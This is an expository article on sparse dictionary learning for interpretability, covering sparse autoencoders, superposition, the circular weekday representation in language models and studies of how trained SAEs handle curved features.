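# Sparse dictionary learning for multidimensional and curved features in neural networks

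## What a sparse autoencoder assumes, and what a curved feature is

Sparse dictionary learning methods represent data vectors as sums of a few vectors from a large learned set, called the dictionary. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks mostly use the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose dictionary consists of single directions. Some features that networks represent don't fit single directions well. For example, language models appear to arrange the seven days of the week around a circle. Since 2024, several groups have built methods that keep the sparse sum but let each term range over a plane, a curve or some other small region.

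### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model computes a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This list, called the activation, is a vector $x$ with $d$ entries, or a point in $d$-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in this vector, such as the language of the text, the first letter of the token or the weekday it names.

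It is hard to identify features from single entries of the activation vector. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers usually look for directions instead. The network represents a feature with direction $v$ by adding $a \cdot v$ to the activation vector, where the number $a$ is the feature's strength on a given token.

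This idea is called the linear representation hypothesis. A well-known precursor comes from word vectors, where the vector from "king" to "queen" is roughly the same as the one from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) credits *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) with popularizing the term, and adopts a distinction that Smith drew in 2024. On the strong reading every feature is a direction, and on the weak reading some features are. Counterexamples can refute the strong reading, and Lee and colleagues include the weekday circle in their list. The weak reading is close to unfalsifiable, but most papers that invoke the hypothesis rely on it.

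Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, divide the linear representation hypothesis differently. They say it has historically combined two claims: that each representation lies along a line, and that the whole activation is a sparse sum of such representations, with only a few present at a time. They dispute only the first. A circle lies in a flat plane, so it is still linear in that sense, but it does not fit on a line.

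A representation can also look curved because researchers are probing for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network trained on records of Othello games, which Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. Linear probes (linear classifiers that take the activation as input) distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. Probes that instead distinguished the player's own stones from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth layer. Anyone who claims that a feature is curved should therefore check whether a better choice of feature would be linear.

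A space of $d$ dimensions has at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model seems to need many more features than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network uses more feature directions than it has dimensions and lets them overlap. A readout along one feature's direction then also picks up part of every overlapping feature that is present, an effect that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) call interference in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Sparsity keeps interference low because features that rarely occur are seldom present at the same time.

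For example, two features whose strengths $a_1$ and $a_2$ are usually zero and never negative can be stored in the single number $h = a_1 - a_2$. When only one feature is present, the sign of $h$ identifies it and the size of $h$ gives its strength. A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, recovers $a_1$ from $h$ and $a_2$ from $-h$. It makes errors only on the rare inputs where both features are present. According to Shi and colleagues, the share of variance that a ReLU decoder leaves unexplained goes to zero as two such features grow sparser, while every linear decoder leaves at least half unexplained.

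*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features a network can store can grow exponentially with its number of neurons, even when a linear readout has to recover each feature. The proof does not show how much of this capacity a trained network uses.

### The sparse autoencoder step by step

If activations are sparse sums of overlapping directions, one can try to recover those directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE attempts this with a single hidden layer, whose units are called latents. There are usually many more than $d$ latents. Each latent $i$ has a decoder direction $v_i$, the direction of the vector it adds to the reconstruction when active.

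For one activation $x$, the encoder first computes a score for every latent:

$$s = W(x - b) + c$$

Here $W$ is a learned matrix, and $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. A nonlinearity then sets most scores to zero. ReLU removes the negative ones. TopK, the variant that Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe as a common choice in recent work, keeps only the $K$ largest scores and then applies ReLU to those. The numbers that remain form the code $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

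$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i v_i$$

Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following sum small over a very large number of activations:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' values. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction worse. TopK needs no penalty, since $K$ caps the number of active latents. The decoder directions all have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the directions to match.

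Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of this kind on 8 billion activations from a 512-neuron layer, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. They chose the simple encoder over stronger dictionary learning algorithms partly because it scales to that much data, and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the network itself cannot access.

In the decoder formula, each latent's value is a single number that the ReLU keeps nonnegative, so a latent can only move the reconstruction some distance along one ray. This is the assumption that matters for curved features. The penalty applies to each latent separately, and no term in the training objective groups latents as parts of the same feature.

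Even when every feature is a direction, an SAE's latents may not match the features one to one. In splitting, one feature is spread over many latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives the example of a small SAE that may have one latent for "math", where a larger one has separate latents for "algebra" and "geometry". In absorption, a feature's main latent fails to fire because a more specific latent has taken over its role. The paper reports a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short". A second latent, specific to "short", fires on that word instead, and its decoder direction already contains some of the "starts with S" direction.

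The sparsity penalty causes absorption. "Short" always begins with S, so one merged latent can replace two without making the reconstruction worse. Chanin and colleagues showed this with four orthogonal artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly, but when one occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all. Neither fault requires curvature, so an untidy set of latents is not in itself a sign that the underlying feature is curved.

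### The weekday circle

Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week in GPT-2 small and in Mistral 7B, two openly available language models. In the right plane, the days sit in calendar order at the corners of a heptagon. If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day $k$ has the position

$$p_k = \left(\cos\tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Two numbers describe such a shape. Its intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position on it, and its embedding dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains it. A circle has intrinsic dimension 1, because an angle specifies any point on it, and embedding dimension 2. In a curved feature, the embedding dimension is larger than the intrinsic dimension. Both dimensions are 1 for a straight line and 2 for a flat disc, so the disc is multidimensional but not curved.

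Suppose a network or an SAE represented the weekday with only one direction of varying strength. If the direction points at Monday, the projections onto it are 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. A ReLU then maps the last four days to zero. Tilting the direction a quarter of the way towards Tuesday breaks the ties but puts the days out of order, from highest projection to lowest: Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday.

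In the data of Engels and colleagues, the radius of the circle also varies, along what they call an "intensity" direction, so the shape resembles a cone. With the tilted direction, a score of 0.43 could come from Sunday at full radius or from Tuesday at a little over half. Recovering both the day and the intensity therefore takes two coordinates, whose angle gives the day and whose length gives the intensity. A single direction also reconstructs the circle poorly, since replacing the seven points with the nearest points on any line through the centre loses exactly half of their total squared distance from the centre.

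An SAE could cover the plane with three decoder directions set 120 degrees apart. Two directions would not be enough, because sums with non-negative weights reach only the wedge between them. With three, most days would need two active latents. If the SAE instead devotes one latent to each day, every day needs only one active latent, so the sparsity penalty favours that solution. Both solutions reconstruct the days well, but the second represents the circle as seven latents with no visible connection.

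Seven points, one for each day of the week, may not be enough to call a circle. Engels and colleagues tested the space between them by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30 the early version lay nearer to the previous day and the late version nearer to the next, so at least some of the space between the points has the expected meaning. They also had models complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 such problems right and Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, got 29. GPT-2 has the circle too but got only 8 right, about what guessing would give, so having a circle doesn't show that a model can calculate with it.

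### Activations as sums of points on manifolds

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, generalise the picture into what they call an additive mixture of manifolds. A manifold, here, is a curved low-dimensional set of points in activation space along which a feature varies. The network has a large stock of them, $\mathcal{M}_1, \ldots, \mathcal{M}_m$, and an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few:

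$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i, \qquad |S| \ll m$$

$S$ is the small set of manifolds active on the token. For the token "Monday" in a diary, it might contain the weekday circle, a ray for capitalised words and a ray for diary entries. The activation would be the sum of the Monday point on the circle and one point on each ray.

Single directions are a special case. A point on the ray with direction $v_i$ is $a_i v_i$, with strength $a_i \geq 0$. If every manifold is a ray, the sum becomes $\sum_i a_i v_i$, which is the SAE's decoder formula without its offset. (Strictly, Bhalla and colleagues require compact manifolds, so the ray must have bounded length.) A point on the circle is $m(\theta) = \cos\theta\, u_1 + \sin\theta\, u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are perpendicular directions and only the angle $\theta$ varies. Superposition also occurs with manifolds, when their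 embedding dimensions add up to more than $d$.

Bhalla and colleagues don't claim that real networks satisfy this model. They use it to prove results before turning to trained models. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope". They use it for the curved, low-dimensional structures on which representations appear to lie, and leave open whether those structures meet the strict definition from differential geometry. Their evidence for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B comes from template prompts in which one quantity varies, such as an age, a temperature or a colour. The activations trace smooth curves and surfaces. But these prompts make the chosen quantity the main source of variation by design, so they are a better test of whether single manifolds exist than of whether ordinary activations are sums of several.

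Another problem for methods that look for small subspaces is that a feature with low intrinsic dimension can have a high embedding dimension. For example, a curve with one coordinate can wind through a great many directions. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Structuring Sparsity*, but they expect trained networks to avoid such features. If each active feature spans $b$ dimensions, the subspaces of $|S|$ active features can avoid overlapping only while $|S| \cdot b \leq d$. Large spans would therefore cause interference, which training should discourage.

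### Older work on sparse codes and subspaces

Most of these ideas predate the study of language models. In 1996 Olshausen and Field fitted a sparse code to natural images and learned a dictionary of small oriented patterns, much like those that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. SAEs descend from that work. In 2000 Hyvärinen and Hoyer instead used independent subspace analysis, in which each unit is a small subspace. The length of an image's projection onto the subspace measures how strongly the unit responds, and this length can stay nearly constant while the projection's position within the subspace changes. Their model reproduced a known property of complex cells in the visual cortex, which respond to an edge largely regardless of its exact phase.

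Statisticians and engineers also studied groups, but started from different problems. The group lasso (Yuan and Lin, 2006) is a regression method that penalises the length of each group of coefficients, so whole groups drop out together, while the coefficients in a remaining group can all be non-zero. Eldar and Bölcskei (2009) studied when signals whose non-zero entries come in blocks can be recovered from few measurements. Sparse subspace clustering (Elhamifar and Vidal, 2013) has no learned dictionary. It writes each data point as a sparse combination of other data points, links each point to those in its combination, and divides the resulting graph into clusters, one for each subspace. The SAEs that spread through interpretability research from 2023 onwards used single directions as their units, as in the 1996 work, instead of groups or subspaces.

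## When a feature needs more than one dimension

If a network represents a text's formality along one direction and its length along another, the activations spread over a plane, but formality and length are still two features. A test for multidimensional features has to distinguish such a pair from the weekday circle. Engels and colleagues proposed one in 2024, in the paper that reported the circle, and then checked whether language models use the circle to calculate with days and months. Two papers from 2026 cast doubt on parts of their interpretation. One suggests that the circle is seven separate states, and the other that at least one model adds days without moving around the circle.

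### Reducible and irreducible features

Engels and colleagues define a feature with $d_f$ dimensions as a function $f$ that assigns a point in $d_f$-dimensional space to every input on which the feature is active. Over a large sample of text these points form a cloud with a probability distribution $p$. The feature is reducible if some rotation $R$ and shift $c$ of the coordinates split each point into two parts, $a$ and $b$,

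$$Rf + c = \begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \end{pmatrix}$$

such that the feature is either separable or a mixture. It is separable if the two parts are independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

It is a mixture if $b$ is zero on some share $w$ of the inputs, with $0 < w < 1$, and the remaining inputs lie elsewhere:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b)$$

The term $\delta(b)$ puts all of its probability at $b = 0$, and the two distributions on the right must not overlap. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift can make it separable or a mixture. Engels and colleagues suggest that the latitude and longitude of places may be a separable pair. Their example of a mixture is dog breed, if the network gives each breed its own direction and only one breed is present at a time.

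Noisy activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replaced them with two indices. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the parts that any rotation can achieve:

$$S(f) = \min_R I(a;b)$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much one part reveals about the other, and it is zero if they are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band:

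$$M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ \mathbb{P}\left(|v \cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v \cdot f + c)^2]}\right)$$

The vector $v$ sets the band's orientation, and the number $c$ sets its position. The band's width is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the points' typical distance from its centre line. Engels and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.1$. A low $S$ suggests that the feature is separable, and a high $M_\epsilon$ suggests that it is a mixture, so an irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

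They computed both indices for two-dimensional clouds only. For $S$, they centred and rescaled the cloud, clipped it to a 6 by 6 square and tried 1,000 rotation angles. At each angle they sorted the points into a 40 by 40 grid and calculated the mutual information from the counts. $S$ is the smallest of the 1,000 values. For $M_\epsilon$, they started with a band that had blurred edges, because a hard edge provides no useful gradient. They then used 10,000 steps of gradient descent to move the band so that it contained as many points as possible, gradually sharpening its edges.

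### Three clouds in a plane

In the simplest reducible case, two independent strengths are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the cloud fills a square. Along the original axes, knowing one strength doesn't help predict the other, so $S$ is zero. A cloud can be reducible without having a unique split. For example, a round Gaussian cloud separates along any pair of perpendicular axes.

A feature that switches between two axes is also reducible. Suppose half the inputs have a strength between 0 and 1 on the first axis and zero on the second, and the other half have the reverse. The two coordinates are dependent, because the first reveals which half an input belongs to. Their mutual information is one bit, and no rotation lowers it. But the feature is a mixture, because a band along either axis contains at least half of the points.

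The two coordinates of the weekday circle depend strongly on each other, even though their correlation is zero when all seven days are equally common. A method that uses only correlations would therefore treat them as unrelated. A first coordinate of 1 means Monday, so the second must be 0, while a first coordinate of −0.90 leaves only 0.43 and −0.43 for the second. Specifying one of seven days takes 2.81 bits, and the coordinates' mutual information is 1.95 bits even at the rotation that minimizes it. No band of the permitted width contains more than two days.

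The table below gives the indices for exact, noise-free versions of the three clouds. The last column is the score Engels and colleagues used to rank their candidates.

| Cloud | $S$ (bits) | $M_{0.1}$ | $S \times (1 - M_{0.1})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent strengths | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |
| One-of-two switch | 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Seven days on a circle | 1.95 | 0.29 | 1.39 |

The ranking is the expected one, but under the exact definition the seven points are reducible. A line through Tuesday and Sunday contains two of the seven days and none of the others, which satisfies the mixture condition with $w = 2/7$. Any slight noise removes the problem, because then no line holds a definite share of the points. Since the definition classifies a heptagon and a slightly blurred heptagon in opposite ways, it can't settle much by itself. The indices are needed too, and they give a degree rather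 than a yes or no. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the degree may be subjective. The result also depends on the text, not only on the network. If the places named in a corpus all lay along one diagonal coastline, their latitude and longitude would stop being independent, although the network had not changed.

### Which candidates scored well

Engels and colleagues found candidate features by grouping SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. They formed 1,000 groups at layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They projected each group's reconstructed activations onto pairs of neighbouring principal components (the directions of greatest variance, in order) and averaged the indices over up to four such planes. The group for days of the week ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th and the one for months 28th. Combining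 the two indices another way gave ranks of 8, 12 and 105.

The ranking had no cutoff score. Engels and colleagues had already picked out these three groups by looking at plots of about 500, so the ranking shows that the indices place known circles near the top. It is weaker evidence that a high score identifies an irreducible feature. They say it is unclear why they did not find more interpretable examples. They may have failed to interpret some high-scoring groups, the grouping method may be too weak, most such features may have more than two dimensions, or there may be few of them.

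In Mistral 7B, they formed about 2,700 groups at layer 8 and inspected roughly 2,000 by eye. They again found circles for the days and months, but no other clear case. Both circles had points missing from GPT-2's, with "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday and "winter" between December and January.

### Intervening on the circle

A shape in a model's activations may not affect its behavior. To test for an effect, Engels and colleagues used the 49 weekday problems from the previous section and 144 month problems of the form "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the month problems correctly, Mistral 7B answered 125, and GPT-2 answered 10. The two larger models did much worse on the weekday problems, and both failed when the same sums appeared as plain modular arithmetic, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

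Engels and colleagues intervened by replacing the starting day inside the network. At one layer, they reduced the activations on the day's token to their five main principal components and trained a linear map from these to the day's position on a unit circle. They then moved the activation's position on that circle to that of a different day. They also replaced everything else in the activation with its average over all the problems, so that the model could not use any other trace of the original day. If the model uses this plane to determine the starting day, its answer should change to match the new day.

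Replacing the circle shifted the model toward the new answer. The shift was measured as the logit (the model's raw score for a token) of the original answer minus that of the new one, over 294 substitutions for weekdays and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, replacing only the circle had nearly the same effect as replacing the whole activation, and usually a larger one than replacing all five principal components. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B the average difference was −2.58, so the new answer scored higher than the original on average. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the starting day to the last token of the prompt.

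They got similar results with the plane they had identified from the SAE groups without using any labelled days. At layer 8 this plane gave −2.01, a somewhat weaker effect than the trained map's. When they moved both to layer 6, the trained map stopped working (0.029), while the SAE plane still gave −2.32. They also set the layer 5 activation to each point on a grid inside and outside the circle, and Mistral 7B's answer depended mostly on the point's angle.

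These experiments show that the models read the starting day from this plane, but not how they add. Engels and colleagues suspected that the models add angles on a circle, as small networks trained only on modular addition are known to do. Their evidence was that the answer also forms a circle in late layers. At layer 25 of Mistral 7B, this circle became visible after they subtracted the parts of the activation that the starting day and the number of days could each explain.

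### Addition in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested this idea on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and found a different procedure. To find the month six months after August, the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 as an ordinary sum, then converts 14 to February. It handles weekdays, hours and plain addition the same way.

The first step was to find where the model does the addition. An optimisation procedure searched for a small subspace of the activation whose contents, when copied from one prompt to another, would change the answer in a predicted way. For example, copying the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. On the last token, just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, copying the starting value, such as October, changed the answer as predicted in more than 95% of cases on the cyclic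 tasks. Just after that block, the success rate for months fell by about 80 percentage points, and a subspace that held the answer appeared.

They then copied results between tasks. Copying the result of "6+8=" into a month prompt should give February if the model represents its answer as a number at that stage. The model produced the predicted month, day or hour at least 40% of the time, and on months it did about as well as it does without intervention. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition prompt gave 14, or sometimes 114, in over 60% of cases, and never made a month more likely. Month prompts with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them produced different numbers. Even when the model got a month problem wrong, such as twenty months after October, the copied result was the correct sum in 63% of interventions.

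They looked for the weekday circle in the same places and found it on the day's own token across the layers. On the last token, they could not reliably find it until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the addition. The late circle that Engels and colleagues saw in Mistral 7B might also come from a conversion from numbers to days, although nobody has yet located such a conversion in that model.

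But the sum itself also lies on circles. Feucht and colleagues could read off the sine and cosine of the sum's angle for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, none of which is the length of a week or a year. Period 10 places sums that end in the same digit at the same angle. Period 2 needs only a line, since whole numbers then alternate between two points. A group of 28 neurons, 0.2% of the feed-forward neurons in layer 18, writes to these planes. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other feed-forward neurons in that layer cut it only to 86%. So the evidence against the angle-adding idea doesn't undermine the case for features with more than one dimension. In Llama 3.1 8B, the addition uses the number planes, while the weekday plane supplies an input and later holds the answer.

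Feucht and colleagues had to use ten times the usual radius to steer the model by changing the number circles, which suggests that these planes alone don't fully determine what later layers do. Their study covers only one model and forward addition. They did not study how the model turns 14 into February, the step where the geometry of the months would most plausibly matter.

### Seven minima around the ring

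The 2024 experiment with "very early on Monday" had suggested that positions between the days have a meaning. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the space between the days is part of the representation at all. They averaged a model's activations over 20 sentences for each day, such as "On Monday, she missed her train", and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. To place a sentence at position $u$ on this curve, they replaced its activation $x$ on the day's token with

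$$x + \sigma(u) - c_s$$

where $\sigma(u)$ is the point on the curve and $c_s$ is the average for the day that the sentence actually names. They did this at layer 2 and watched what changed at the end of the sentence, mostly at layer 28.

As the activation moved around the ring in Llama 3.1 8B, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. If the ring were a continuous scale, equal steps around it should have roughly equal effects. Earlier work had found that networks often react little to small disturbances of the activations they normally produce, and more strongly to disturbances of unusual ones. This suggests that the model normally occupies the regions around the seven days but not the arcs between them.

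Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly by computing the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the layer-28 activation with respect to the layer-2 activation, on a grid of points inside, on and outside the ring. The size of this matrix measures how strongly a small push at layer 2 affects layer 28, whatever the push's direction. This size had seven minima, one at each day, which extended inwards and outwards like spokes. The next table gives sensitivity midway between days as a multiple of sensitivity at the days, for pushes in different directions.

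| Direction of the push | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All directions together | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction perpendicular to the days' subspace | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |

The contrast is large only for pushes along the ring. For all directions together, it is 12% in Llama 3.1 8B and disappears in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. We would also expect high sensitivity along the ring between two days whenever a later layer has to distinguish the days. The result therefore shows that later layers sort the plane into seven regions, but it doesn't establish that the areas between them lie outside the model's normal activations. Gupta and colleagues say that researchers don't yet know whether low sensitivity reliably marks normal activations.

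Their controls test a simpler explanation, that the staircase comes from the seven weekday words in the model's vocabulary. They chose sentences that a weekday is unlikely to follow, with a total weekday probability of 0.021, compared with 0.739 for the arithmetic prompts used in earlier work. They also removed the 14 weekday tokens from the output before measuring the change. The effect became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens that followed the sevenfold pattern most closely were not weekday words and did not resemble them in the model's output weights. The arithmetic prompts gave much the same pattern. The response became smooth only when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output, where Wurgaft and colleagues had reported smooth steering earlier in 2026.

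### What might lie between the days

A continuous ring would also need inputs that fall between the days, most obviously times of day. Gupta and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. Early hours shifted the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as in the 2024 experiment. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

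They then asked the model to complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the part of the early-to-late difference that lies off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day off the ring, and the 2024 observation is no longer evidence that the ring is continuous.

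Uncertainty between two days doesn't fill the arcs either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed on the spoke of one of the two days. As the wording became more balanced, its distance from the centre fell by 21 to 27%. This is clear for days two or three apart, but neighbouring spokes are too close together to separate well. Gupta and colleagues took this reading at the final full stop, which is not ideal, because they found that in ordinary text the ring shrinks to about a tenth of its size after the weekday token.

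In 32,799 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday, the points for a single day scattered by 0.65 of the ring's radius, enough to overlap with the neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 of the radius, and seven clusters appeared. The preceding text had shifted the seven points as a group, without rotating them.

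These excerpts all end in the name of a day, so we can't tell from them whether other words fall between days. The "weekend" point in Mistral 7B suggests that some might. But one such word would not show that the ring is continuous, since "weekend" could be an eighth discrete state.

Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are a discrete concept, and leave continuous ones such as colour for later work. *Features Emerge as Discrete States* (Miao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) bears on one continuous quantity, position in space. It examined Dora-VAE, a model that compresses a 3D object into a set of vectors, each tied to a point sampled from the object, and rebuilds the shape from them. Miao and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 latents on these vectors for 53,000 objects. Most latents fired in stripes along a single axis, so a latent indicated that a point lay in a certain region,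 but its strength did not indicate how far along the axis the point was. They then gradually turned off single latents, 848,000 times in all, and tracked the error in the rebuilt shape. Typically the error barely changed, then jumped, then levelled off, and the jumps were sharpest for the latents that mattered most. Parts of a shape vanished and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding.

Miao and colleagues conclude that the model stores position in discrete states. The stripes are weak evidence for this, because the sparsity limit favours latents that each cover a small region, as it does with the weekday circle. The jumps are better evidence, since they occur in the model's own output. But turning down a latent moves the vector off the path between positions, where a network can respond abruptly even if it doesn't store positions discretely. Moving the vectors step by step from one position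 to the next, as Gupta and colleagues did with days, would be a fairer test.

### One feature or seven

If the weekday representation consists of seven spokes, it is reducible under the exact definition of Engels and colleagues. The coordinate perpendicular to Monday's spoke is zero on every Monday input and non-zero on all the others, so the feature is a mixture with $w = 1/7$. Splitting off the days one at a time leaves seven one-dimensional features that never occur together, like the breeds of dog.

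This reading conflicts with another part of their theory. Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis to say that an activation is a sparse sum of irreducible features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Neighbouring days are only about 51 degrees apart in the weekday plane, with a cosine of 0.62. If the days are seven features, they are nowhere near perpendicular, and if they are one feature, it is reducible. (The plane doesn't contain everything that distinguishes the days, since seven averages can span six dimensions, so the full directions may be further apart.)

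Evidence that the model uses the order of the days around the circle would justify calling the arrangement one feature, but there is little such evidence. The 2024 interventions would succeed just as well if later layers only checked which of seven sectors the activation lay in, and Llama 3.1 8B adds days without rotating anything around the weekday circle. Gupta and colleagues don't regard the circular layout as spurious, but they note that correlations in the training data can produce one. Grouping the seven days still accurately describes where their representations lie, but not yet how the model computes.

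In an appendix, Engels and colleagues considered a criterion based on how the model uses a representation. For a fixed set of prompts, a subspace of the activation is a representation space if copying its contents from any prompt to any other always changes the answer to match the prompt they came from. The representation is multidimensional if this space has more than one dimension and no smaller subspace works. Seven discrete points in a plane, one for each day of the week, could pass this test if no single direction is enough to transfer the day. They did not adopt the criterion as their main definition because someone has to choose the prompts in advance, which rules out an automatic search for unknown features.

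A third approach looks for the most economical description of a network's activations. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ single directions from a fixed dictionary, each with a nonnegative strength. They prove that this dictionary is unique under certain conditions. Under these conditions, no other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer active directions, and any dictionary with fewer directions in total must sometimes use at least twice as many active ones. The "atomic" features are the directions that such a description requires.

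This criterion determines which single directions count as features, so it isn't an alternative to a test for multidimensional ones. The theory doesn't apply to the weekday plane because the plane violates two of the proof's assumptions. The proof requires that no small set of dictionary directions be linearly dependent, but an SAE needs at least three directions to cover the plane, and any three directions in a plane are dependent. The proof also requires inputs that combine the features in every possible way, but a token names only one weekday.

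If features are single directions, a larger SAE should find many of the same ones as a smaller SAE, which suggests a possible test. A circle has no preferred directions, and when Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten latents on an artificial circle, its decoder directions spread out around it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg trained SAEs on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger one, up to 131,072 latents. But they counted two directions as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45 degrees. If eight or more evenly spaced latents cover a circle, each would have a match in any larger even covering. A high match rate at this threshold is therefore compatible with curved features, and distinguishing them from single directions would take a much stricter threshold.

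## What trained sparse autoencoders do with known curved features

In principle, an SAE can represent a circle with three latents or with dozens. Bhalla and colleagues tested trained SAEs on curved features whose shapes were already known, first with artificial manifolds and then with Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts that vary one quantity. In the language model, their SAEs spread each manifold over many overlapping latents. A year earlier, another group had asked whether this spreading gets worse as SAEs grow.

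### Capture, shattering and dilution

An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents rebuilds every point on it. For a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ with embedding dimension $k$, capture at precision $\varepsilon$ requires a group $G$ of at most $k$ latents such that

$$\Big\|m - \sum_{i \in G} z_i(m)\, v_i\Big\| \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } m \in \mathcal{M}$$

where $z_i(m)$ is the value of latent $i$ at the point $m$. The values then serve as coordinates. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised encoder achieves this if the dictionary contains $k$ directions that span the manifold's subspace, its directions overlap little, and the reconstruction error is low.

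In shattering, each latent fires on its own stretch of the manifold, and the stretches barely overlap. In dilution, several latents fire at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. Both are forms of tiling and can reconstruct the manifold well.

Bhalla and colleagues tell the three regimes apart by looking at which latents fire together. They fit a statistical model that assigns each pair of latents a coupling, which is positive if the two fire together more often than expected from the rest of the code and negative if less often. They then identify a group's regime from its size and the average sign of its couplings.

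| Regime | Size of the group | Latents active at one point | Signs of the couplings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About $k$ | The whole group | Mostly positive |
| Shattering | Much larger than $k$ | One or a few | Mostly negative |
| Dilution | Much larger than $k$ | A small subset that overlaps with its neighbours | Mixed |

The threshold between "mostly" and "mixed" is a free choice. The limit of $k$ latents is also slightly too strict for an SAE, which needs three latents rather than two to cover the plane of a circle. Two latents account for less than three quarters of the circle's variance at best.

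### Restricted R²

To score capture, Bhalla and colleagues measure how much of a manifold the best few latents rebuild. They call the score restricted $R^2$ and compute it as follows:

1. Run the SAE on a large set of activations, and keep those in which the manifold is active.
2. Choose the decoder direction that explains the most variance in the manifold's true contribution to these activations. Subtract what it explains, choose the next direction from the remainder, and continue until there are $n$ latents.
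3. Set all other latents to zero and decode, using the values the SAE actually produced.
4. Compare the result $\hat{m}$ with the true contribution $m$, whose mean is $\bar{m}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \|m - \hat{m}\|^2}{\sum \|m - \bar{m}\|^2}$$

If the value is near 1 at $n = k$, the SAE has captured the manifold. If the value rises only when $n$ is much larger than $k$, the SAE has spread the manifold over more latents than its subspace requires.

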